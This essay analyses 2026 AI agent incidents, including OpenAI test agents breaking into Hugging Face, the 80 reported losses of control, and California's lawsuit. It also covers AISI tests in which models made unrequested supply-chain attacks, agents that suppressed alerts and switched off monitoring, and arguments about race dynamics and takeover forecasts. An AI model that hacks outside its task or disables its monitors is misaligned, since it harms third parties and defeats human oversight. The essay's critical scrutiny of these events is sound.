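Incident databases have a different problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from press reports and uses AI to write the summaries. It has at least three entries for the July break-in: OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026). Counting entries would therefore count this event at least three times. The first entry also states that no customer data was stolen, although the agents had read a private benchmark file from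 a user's account. The monitor can also undercount, because it misses incidents that the press doesn't report.

### A hundred notices and eighty losses of control

By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't prove that the recipient was hacked. The activity ranged from using exposed passwords to turning public web pages into message boards. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in remained the most severe case the company had found. OpenAI was still searching its records and expected to notify more organisations.

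On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

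Even if OpenAI did supply the figure of 80, it may not mean 80 attacks. The attorney general's office has also called the July attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. An agent that gets past an internet filter to ask a chatbot a question has arguably escaped control, but it hasn't attacked anyone. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give details, so outsiders can't sort the serious cases from the trivial ones. The 80 incidents also can't be compared directly with the 100 notices, because one incident may affect several organisations or none.

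The complaint mentions "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which might suggest stolen patient records. If this refers to the Medicare case, TechSpot's account is less alarming. The only confirmed unauthorised access was to the statistics portal, and the agent's contacts with several other Australian government sites involved public information. It is harder to excuse OpenAI for waiting until September to notify the authorities about something that happened in June.

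OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework to spot agents that depart from their instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support him. But sharing a fault with competitors doesn't excuse it, and Pusateri doesn't dispute the figure of 80 in his quoted answers.

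California asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on searching its records. The court may count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. California also wants the judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these demands probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

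In its complaint, California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It thus agrees with the sceptics that the break-in was negligence, but still considers the agents dangerous. It also warns of attacks on power grids and hospitals, but this is a prediction, because none of the incidents in the table involved either.

### Rates from tests and from daily work

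AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos Preview, has published some results that include the total number of test runs, so a rate can be calculated. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 16%, which overstates the share of runs that went wrong, because a run with one such action often had another.

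AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

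This looks as if the newer model is nearly five times as badly behaved, but that doesn't follow. A completed attack requires the model to attempt one and then succeed:

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and the older one succeeds in 21% of its attempts and the newer one in 97%. The older model then completes an attack in 6.3% of runs and the newer one in about 29%, entirely because the newer one is more skilled. The reason for the increase matters to the developer, though not to the victim, because training a model to stay within its task won't look any less successful than before if attempts haven't increased.

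These results don't apply directly to a firm's invoice agent. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off in the Astra test and in the July tests described in OpenAI's incident report, but they would normally be on for a customer's agent. The networks were simulated. The tasks involved hacking, so the model already had hacking tools and a reason to look for weaknesses. An agent sorting invoices has much less reason to tamper with somebody's software. The tests better show what a model may do when the usual safeguards fail.

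OpenAI has published figures on something closer to daily work, the programming agents it runs internally. By March 2026, it had monitored them for five months with a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs. It raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them caused by people deliberately testing the system. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. AISI's 8% is at least 1,600 times as high.

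Most of this gap probably comes from the tasks, since ordinary programming gives an agent few occasions to attack anyone. But the low figure comes from a monitor that OpenAI built, and it leaves out anything the monitor missed. The monitoring also ended before the agents' activities of May to July. In the lawsuit, California cites a later report by OpenAI that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI's figure is good evidence that visible trouble was rare in its programming work up to March, but it is weaker evidence about hidden trouble.

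### What companies report

In a VentureBeat survey of 102 specialists at organisations with more than 100 employees, about 46% reported an incident or near miss involving agents in the previous 12 months. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, only 6% had a confirmed breach, and the other 40% caught the problem before it did serious damage.

Six per cent of 102 is about six organisations. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be from about 3% to 12%. The near misses are harder to interpret, because a company might count one blocked odd request as a near miss, while one with no monitoring won't notice anything to report. One in five respondents said they had no automatic way of detecting unauthorised actions by agents.

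The figure also counts companies, not tasks. If a typical firm gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day, 250 days a year, and 6% of such firms have one breach a year, there is about one breach for every 4 million tasks. An agent can therefore be very reliable on each task even though breaches are fairly common among the firms that use it.

Other surveys asked about precautions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 security professionals for a study published in March 2026. It found that 68% of organisations couldn't confidently tell an agent's actions from an employee's, and 74% of respondents said agents often received more access than they needed. Salt Security found that only 17.5% of companies could automatically stop an agent that was behaving suspiciously. Salt sells security software, so it benefits from such findings. Inc. Russia doesn't name sponsors for the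 other two surveys, but it warns that the samples are small.

In the VentureBeat survey, 60% of organisations that give each agent its own digital identity could cut off an agent's access within minutes. Only 33% could do so where agents shared accounts, because staff first had to work out which keys the agent was using. These figures don't depend on how people define an incident.

Security vendors often claim more than their evidence supports. In an article by Higgins for IT Brew, the founder of the security company CYGNVS says agents have led to a spike in incidents, but the article gives no figures. The article is more useful in explaining why even harmless access costs money. If an agent opens an employee database, the company has to find out whose data it read, which countries' laws apply and whether to notify a regulator.

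### Losses in money

The clearest public cost is what OpenAI is spending to clean up after its own test agents. It is searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 advanced chips, at more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. The organisations that received notices also have to investigate, and none of the surveys estimates the cost of that work.

Insurers' records would be better evidence than surveys, because an insurer usually checks that a loss happened before paying for it. The records would still miss some harm caused by agents. If two thirds of organisations can't distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's, some will report an agent's mistake as an ordinary error and others will blame an unknown thief.

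The absence of any known very large loss is only partly reassuring. Even if none of the 80 or so incidents OpenAI reportedly admitted to did major damage, the chance of it per incident could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). A few severe incidents could cause greater losses than all the minor ones combined, and a short record may not contain any yet.

### The outages of November 2026

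In mid-November, several large computer systems failed within a week. The causes below are the ones companies and officials gave, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) and Sunnucks's *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
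| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had been installing since the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | All US flights grounded for over four hours | The installation of a router in Arkansas |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments delayed | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
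| 17 November | National Security Agency | A classified internal network | The agency said only that it failed during routine maintenance |

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry had blamed the recent outages on "SI". The letters stand for "super intelligence", but President Trump uses that phrase for AI in general, so Mullin may have meant only new AI software. PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026) reports his explanation that AI programs write and repair code in old systems, each change forces others, and the old systems can't keep up. Mullin said the theory was someone else's but made sense to him. He also called the failures "individually unrelated" and said he was 98% certain that no foreign adversary was responsible.

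None of the reported causes supports the theory. Microsoft ruled out "AI / agents", and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* notes that officials and companies have found no evidence of malicious AI activity. But these are the organisations' own accounts, and Bri Frost of the security company Cloud Range told Sunnucks that such denials usually come before the investigation is over.

T.J. Marlin, the founder of Guardrail Technologies, argued that so many failures were "statistically improbable" as a coincidence and pointed to a shared cause, such as AI (Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026)). Whether he is right depends on how often large systems normally fail, which he didn't say. If newsworthy outages happen independently and average one a week, only about 3% of years will include a week with six or more. If they average two a week, about 58% of years will. Reporters also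 look harder for outages after the first few, so outages may have been more likely than usual to make the news that week.

Senator Mark Warner suggested a less direct but more plausible link. He said AI tools now find flaws so quickly that companies and agencies have to rush out many patches, and rushed patches break things. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also blamed the patching and upgrading of old systems, though he didn't attribute it to AI. If Warner is right, AI contributed to the outages without any agent misbehaving. But nobody has shown that any of the failed updates patched a flaw that AI had found, and Microsoft didn't explain what its network fix was for.

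### Amodei's botnet forecast

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the July swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one party's control. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

This scenario goes far beyond anything on record. The July agents got into parts of one company's systems. Security experts cited by IBTimes UK doubt the scenario for two reasons. The internet consists of many networks running different software, so a method that works on one may fail on the next, and an AI botnet would need a great deal of computing power.

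It would also be hard to make such a botnet "persistent". The July agents depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping the models. A lasting botnet would need either its own supply of powerful chips or ordinary malware that works without a language model. Criminals have built botnets from ordinary malware for many years. Agents could make this faster, but nobody has shown that they could do it across the whole internet.

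The forecast is untested, since its window runs from March to September 2027. It will also be difficult to score, because Amodei wrote only that a swarm *could be capable* of taking over the internet. If no takeover happens by the end of September 2027, that would not prove that no swarm was capable of one. A fairer test would measure how far agents can spread across a large simulated network with many kinds of software and working defences. Amodei runs a company that competes with OpenAI, and he was arguing for slower development, so his word alone isn't enough. Still, serious harm would require much less than a takeover of the whole internet. An attack that disabled one widely used provider could disrupt banks and airlines.

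### Ordinary software sold as agents

Some products sold as agents are barely agents. Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, estimated in 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real", and called the rest "agent-washing". According to SC Media's *AI’s brightest promise may be its biggest risk*, some sellers had relabelled old scripts and macros, which repeat a fixed list of steps, as agents. Gartner's definition requires a system to plan, act and adapt towards a goal without constant human direction.

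The estimate is more than a year old, and agents have improved considerably since then. It also counts sellers rather than customers, so if the 130 include the largest companies, most buyers may have real agents even though most sellers don't offer them. Gartner also expected 40% of agent projects to be canceled by 2027, partly because of inflated expectations.

A macro with access to a bank account can still make a wrong payment, but it won't follow instructions hidden in an invoice, because it doesn't interpret what it reads. Buyers who pay for an agent and get a macro therefore get less usefulness than advertised, but also less risk. This mislabelling makes the surveys harder to interpret. If half of the firms that say they use agents actually have relabelled macros, and all the breaches happened at the other half, a 6% breach rate among all the firms would mean 12% among those with real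 agents.

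## What commercial pressure explains

Sellers relabel macros as agents because buyers want agents. Both sides of the wider dispute also cite commercial incentives. People who consider the risks real point to competitive pressure, while people who consider them hype point to the publicity companies get from talk of danger. Both incentives are real, but they don't show how dangerous the products are.

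### Why buyers prefer agents that ask less often

The argument from competition is that buyers have good reason to prefer agents that need fewer approvals, which puts pressure on sellers to remove them. If an agent takes 30 steps to finish a task and its user spends a minute approving each one, the user can get through 16 tasks in an eight-hour day. If the agent needs only one approval per task, the same user can supervise 480. Buyers will tend to choose the second agent, and a rival whose product still requires 30 approvals has to match it or lose customers.

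Mistakes don't necessarily change the buyer's mind. Suppose each task is worth $5, full supervision prevents every mistake, and the agent that asks once makes a $2,000 mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks.

| Per day | Asks at every step | Asks once |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 16 | 480 |
| Value of the work | $80 | $2,400 |
| Average loss from mistakes | $0 | $960 |
| Left for the buyer | $80 | $1,440 |

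The buyer makes more with the riskier agent even after paying for its mistakes, so competition can increase autonomy without making it excessive. Autonomy can become excessive when buyers underestimate the losses or someone else bears them. If each mistake also costs a stranger $4,000, the total loss is $2,880 a day, which is more than the work is worth, but the buyer still makes $1,440.

Customers can't easily judge an agent's security, and security failures can harm outsiders. A customer who tries an agent for a week can't tell whether it would obey an instruction hidden in next month's email. Hugging Face, for example, had to clean up after a test it had no part in.

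### From plugins to whole computers

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot browse the web, run code and use services such as Expedia. AutoGPT came out the same month. In October 2024 Anthropic began offering a model that could operate a computer through its screen. OpenClaw, which usually has all of its user's privileges, followed in November 2025, 32 months after OpenAI announced plugins.

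That is quick, but it doesn't prove that competition overrode caution, because the models also improved. AutoGPT mostly got stuck, and it is reasonable to trust a more reliable agent to do more. Commercial pressure also doesn't easily explain OpenClaw, which Steinberger was giving away. Its users wanted a powerful assistant before any company had pushed one on them.

Sales have certainly grown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion. (An S-1 is the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October.)

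Anthropic has a financial reason to offer autonomy, because an agent that works unattended for hours uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of the company's computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. One contract, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available, which Anthropic expects in December. That is about 55% of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

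Anthropic isn't desperate for money, however. Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The $80.7 billion net loss that made headlines came mostly from having to record a loss as Anthropic's shares became more valuable, because it had raised money through notes that convert into shares.

The best evidence of competitive pressure is a change to a safety rule. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Better models can't explain why the policy depends on the company's lead over competitors. UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO* reports that more than 80 researchers, executives and academics later called the company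 reckless and accused it of weakening its commitments.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview two months after dropping the pledge, so competition doesn't decide everything. The company's legal structure should also give it some protection from shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, and that a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Even with that majority, the founders still have to keep Anthropic's customers.

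### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about competition into a small mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Precautions slow a team down, and skill speeds it up.
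- With probability s the winner's AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. It also adds a risk of ε in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of them. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

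se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Some values show how it behaves.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (µ) | Safety chosen (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 40% |

The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It becomes safer when winning depends more on skill, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

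The model also shows why a cautious team might not want to slow down alone. Suppose one of the two teams in the first row switches to total safety while the other stays at 0.5. The careful team wins only 12.5% of the time, and its average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the other team usually wins. If both teams switched, there would be no disasters and each team's payoff would double to 0.5.

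This is close to the position Anthropic now takes. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The reasoning holds up in the model, but it is convenient for a company, which can always point to a competitor that hasn't stopped.

The least intuitive result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams in the first row know their own capabilities. It is also 67% if each knows the other's. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. AI companies publish test scores with every new model, so they know a good deal about each other.

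### Where the model fits the market

The model assumes that a single winner takes the prize, which doesn't fit the AI market well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products side by side, and a company that comes second this month can come first the next. Companies can also learn from a bad agent's failures and fix it, whereas the model ends with the first disaster. Companies that compete over many small rounds have more reason to protect their reputations.

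Anthropic's research plans are closer to the model of a race with one winner. According to Mowshowitz, its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If the first company to succeed did leave the others behind, the market would look much more like such a race.

The model also treats safety purely as a cost. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that a system needs some safety to work at all. This is true of faults that customers notice, since few people will keep paying for an agent that deletes their files, but less true of vulnerability to prompt injection, which customers may not notice until someone attacks them. The commenter also suggests adding a government regulator, which the model lacks.

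The model is too optimistic in assuming that teams suffer from any disaster they cause, which discourages them from taking risks. A company whose agent damages a stranger's computers may pay for only part of the damage, or none of it.

The model can't be evidence that AI is dangerous, though people sometimes cite it that way. Armstrong and colleagues state that they "simply assume" a definite probability of disaster that rises as teams skimp on precautions, and then work out how competition changes the risk. If the product were harmless whatever precautions its maker took, skimping on them would not cause a disaster.

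### Danger as advertising

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic, writing that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said, "This is not a marketing stunt." Eight days later the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx replied that such stories attract the press and impress investors. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) advised readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is going.

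The argument that AI companies benefit from talk of danger predates most agents. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. The journalist Brian Merchant replied in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI wanted people to talk about doom because it stood to gain most if they believed its product could remake the world.

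The media scholar Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI help sell it, though he doesn't accuse anybody of lying. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for stock market listings worth a trillion dollars, so they have to persuade investors that they own an extraordinarily powerful technology. A sincere warning helps with that as much as a cynical one, because an AI able to wipe out civilisation would presumably also be able to handle routine work such as email.

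A columnist in Mint who has written a book on persuasion adds that companies look responsible when they are first to point out the risks of their own products, and can then offer to protect the public from risks they created. In *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (The Indian Express, 2026), a policy scholar at IIT Bombay argues that words such as "agents" and "messages" make statistical software sound like a humanlike worker, and therefore more productive than it is.

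These critics are right that a warning can work as an advertisement whatever its author intended. But Serazio's joke leaves out that customers want an assistant to be obedient as well as capable. A story about agents attacking another company suggests that they are capable but don't do as they're told. That may appeal more to an investor betting on future models than to an office manager who has to connect an agent to the office email this week.

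### Do warnings raise sales or valuations?

If fear sold AI to customers, companies would probably use it in their paid advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found that they promoted efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies seem to think customers would rather hear about help with their work than about danger.

Critics who say AI warnings help attract investors often point to spring 2023. In March an open letter called for a pause in AI development, in May industry leaders signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and technology shares rose sharply. But a few days before the May statement, the chipmaker Nvidia published a very strong sales forecast, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that could have risen in response to their warnings.

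Anthropic's filing is weaker evidence than its long list of risks suggests. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They range from human extinction to the chief executive's reputation (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves out a serious one. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a great many.

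Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down danger in the filing. He finds only brief mentions of existential risk and an effort to sound like a normal company. He takes the risk of extinction very seriously, so he may expect more alarm than a neutral reader would. Still, if danger were Anthropic's main attraction for investors, the filing was the place to emphasise it. The Mint columnist's firefighter comparison fits the filing better, because Anthropic presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

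The September warnings did not obviously help the industry's finances either. In October the data centre company Firmus withdrew a listing of nearly $5 billion after investors resisted its valuation, and OpenAI indicated that its annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion previously reported (The Indian Express' *A reality check on AI boom* (2026)). Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth over the summer to customers' dislike of some of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's. It would be as wrong to blame the warnings for these disappointments as it was to credit them with the rally of 2023. The idea that warnings raise valuations will remain a plausible guess until somebody compares investors who heard a warning with similar investors who didn't.

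### Rules that only large firms can meet

Companies may also benefit when fear leads to regulation. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) that developers who have spent billions on a model resent competitors who give theirs away. He says these developers frighten governments into passing rules that crush such competitors.

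The arithmetic partly supports him. If a law required an annual audit that cost $10 million, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of the about $33 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026. A company with $20 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on the audit.

Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced models reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Open models are a harder problem, because exempting small companies doesn't help if the rule requires something that developers of open models can't do. In July two members of Congress proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to suspend them or shut them down (Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). A developer can do this with a model it runs on its own servers, but not with one that thousands of people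 have downloaded.

Another version of the argument is that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from rules about present harm. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts this tactic with the tobacco industry's response to research on smoking in the 1950s. Cigarette companies cast doubt on a known danger, whereas he thinks AI companies fill the debate with possible future ones. An essay in Scientific American similarly accuses the laboratories of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios. This complaint became weaker in 2026, when agents began breaking into real companies.

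The people who oppose new rules have financial interests too. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed "doomsday narratives" and wanted companies to move as fast as possible. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. Mark Zuckerberg agreed with him, and his company, Meta, both sells AI and gives some of its models away. Ng makes his living teaching people to use AI. Almost everyone in this debate has a financial interest, so having one isn't enough to refute a person's argument.

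### What admitting danger costs

Drawing on a New York Post investigation, Hussain suggests that the summer's incidents were disclosed in a carefully planned order. Anthropic reported incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in.

But Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in before either company knew whose agents were responsible, which counts against the idea that OpenAI planned the publicity. After that, OpenAI could choose its wording but not whether the public would hear of the attack.

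OpenAI also passed up later chances to advertise how dangerous its agents could be. Outsiders revealed the agents' activity on the German wiki. In September, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reported that researchers had also traced an attack on RubyGems, a site where programmers download code, to OpenAI's agents. The researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been on the site but called their actions "benign", which would be odd if the company wanted them to look dangerous.

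The wording of the July announcement is easier to criticise. OpenAI and Hugging Face presented themselves as partners, and Heather Ceylan, the head of security at the software company Box, complained that "both companies look great". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that it was a PR announcement first and an admission of guilt second. He also accused OpenAI of being "completely reckless", with too few safeguards, badly built sandboxes and too little monitoring. His two complaints are compatible, since a company can cause a real accident through carelessness and then describe it in a flattering way.

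OpenAI may have gained publicity from the July announcement, but it also faced a lawsuit from California and the cost of searching its records, and it shelved a model it had planned to release in October. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but the announcement can't have prompted that inquiry, because Axios reports that it had begun earlier. In its filing, Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident at *any* leading developer could damage Anthropic's business through a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

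In response, the Mint columnist points to the $5 billion fine Facebook paid after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained millions of users' data. He suggests viewing the fine as an investment in Facebook's reputation for influencing people. But one could say this about any penalty. If escaping punishment and paying billions are both advertising, no outcome could count against the theory.

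The argument that companies publicize these risks as advertising is fairly persuasive for predictions about future models, which carry little risk for the company and may impress people. It is much less persuasive when a company admits that its current product attacked a third party, because the admission could be used against it in a lawsuit. The argument is weaker still if the victim has already gone to the police.

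### What a motive can show

Neither argument can settle whether the risks are real. A company under pressure to take risks may still be selling something harmless, and a warning may be true even if someone profits from it. Ng compares AI to aviation, where engineers made flying safe by finding and fixing problems. He means to reassure people, but early aeroplanes did crash, and engineers improved them because they took the crashes seriously.

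Sincerity doesn't settle the question either, because people can sincerely believe a warning that is wrong. A law professor writing in Undark believed that most people who signed the 2023 statement were genuinely worried, though she saw market forces at work too. Coxon gave up his job, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a sales pitch. But Jones (2026) complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that Coxon offered little detail about how AI would kill everyone and no evidence that it would.

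A commercial motive can justify giving less weight to a claim that nobody has checked. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and then its maker says that it is. If the company would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 45% of safe ones, the reader should raise the estimate to 33%. If it would warn about 90% of safe models too, the estimate should stay at 20%.

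A company's warning should not lower the probability that its model is dangerous below 20%, unless the company warns about safe models more often than about dangerous ones. So a sceptic can't conclude from a company's greed that its product is safe. Similarly, if OpenAI would call its agents' actions benign whatever they had done, its doing so isn't evidence that they were harmless or that the company is covering something up.

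A statement that hurts the speaker deserves more weight because people are less likely to make it if it's false. OpenAI's account of the alert it ignored in June is therefore more believable than its remarks about how capable its models are. Evidence that outsiders can check doesn't depend on the speaker's motives. The flaws Mozilla had to repair in Firefox would have been real even if Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview purely to impress investors.

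## Would genuine AI be contained rather than released?

Some sceptics doubt that a company would rent out a truly powerful AI, and anyone can rent the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic by the month. They give more weight to that availability than to the companies' statements.

This argument has two versions, both found mostly in online discussions. The safety version is that nobody would let the public use a dangerous system, so the systems on sale aren't dangerous. The economic version is that the owner of a truly general AI would use it to take over other industries instead of selling access to it.

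People who worry about human-level AI often expect it to be released rather than contained. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that do most tasks as well as a human expert. The essay argues that nobody should build AGI without being sure they can control it, but predicts that AGI would almost inevitably become widely available under current conditions.

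### What the safety argument needs

Written out, the safety argument is short:

1. If a system is genuine AI, its developer will contain it.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic have not contained the models they sell.
3. So those models are not genuine AI.

The argument is logically valid and the models are on sale, so its conclusion depends on whether a developer of genuine AI would contain it. The developer would have to recognise the danger, be able to contain the system, and bear enough of the possible harm to want to. Rivals would also have to refrain from releasing an equivalent, because containing one system achieves little if the public can get another like it.

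If each of the four conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). The 80% is invented, but an argument that needs all four conditions to hold is less likely to be correct than it sounds.

The sceptic also has to define genuine AI before checking whether it is for sale. Otherwise they could disqualify any system simply because it is on sale, and no evidence could count against the claim. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, complains that "human-level AI" leaves open which humans and which abilities. He prefers to define AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

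OpenAI may already be selling genuine AI, by its own account. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 2026 press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company thinks Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI. However, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't officially call the model AGI and that Brockman was giving his personal view. His remark doesn't establish that Astra is AGI, so its release doesn't refute the claim that genuine AI would be contained. The release is a much better test of the claim that companies don't release dangerous systems, because OpenAI rated the model's danger before releasing it.

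### A model rated Critical and then sold

OpenAI rates its models' risks under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. The company began releasing Astra 27 days later.

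| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and delayed its release |
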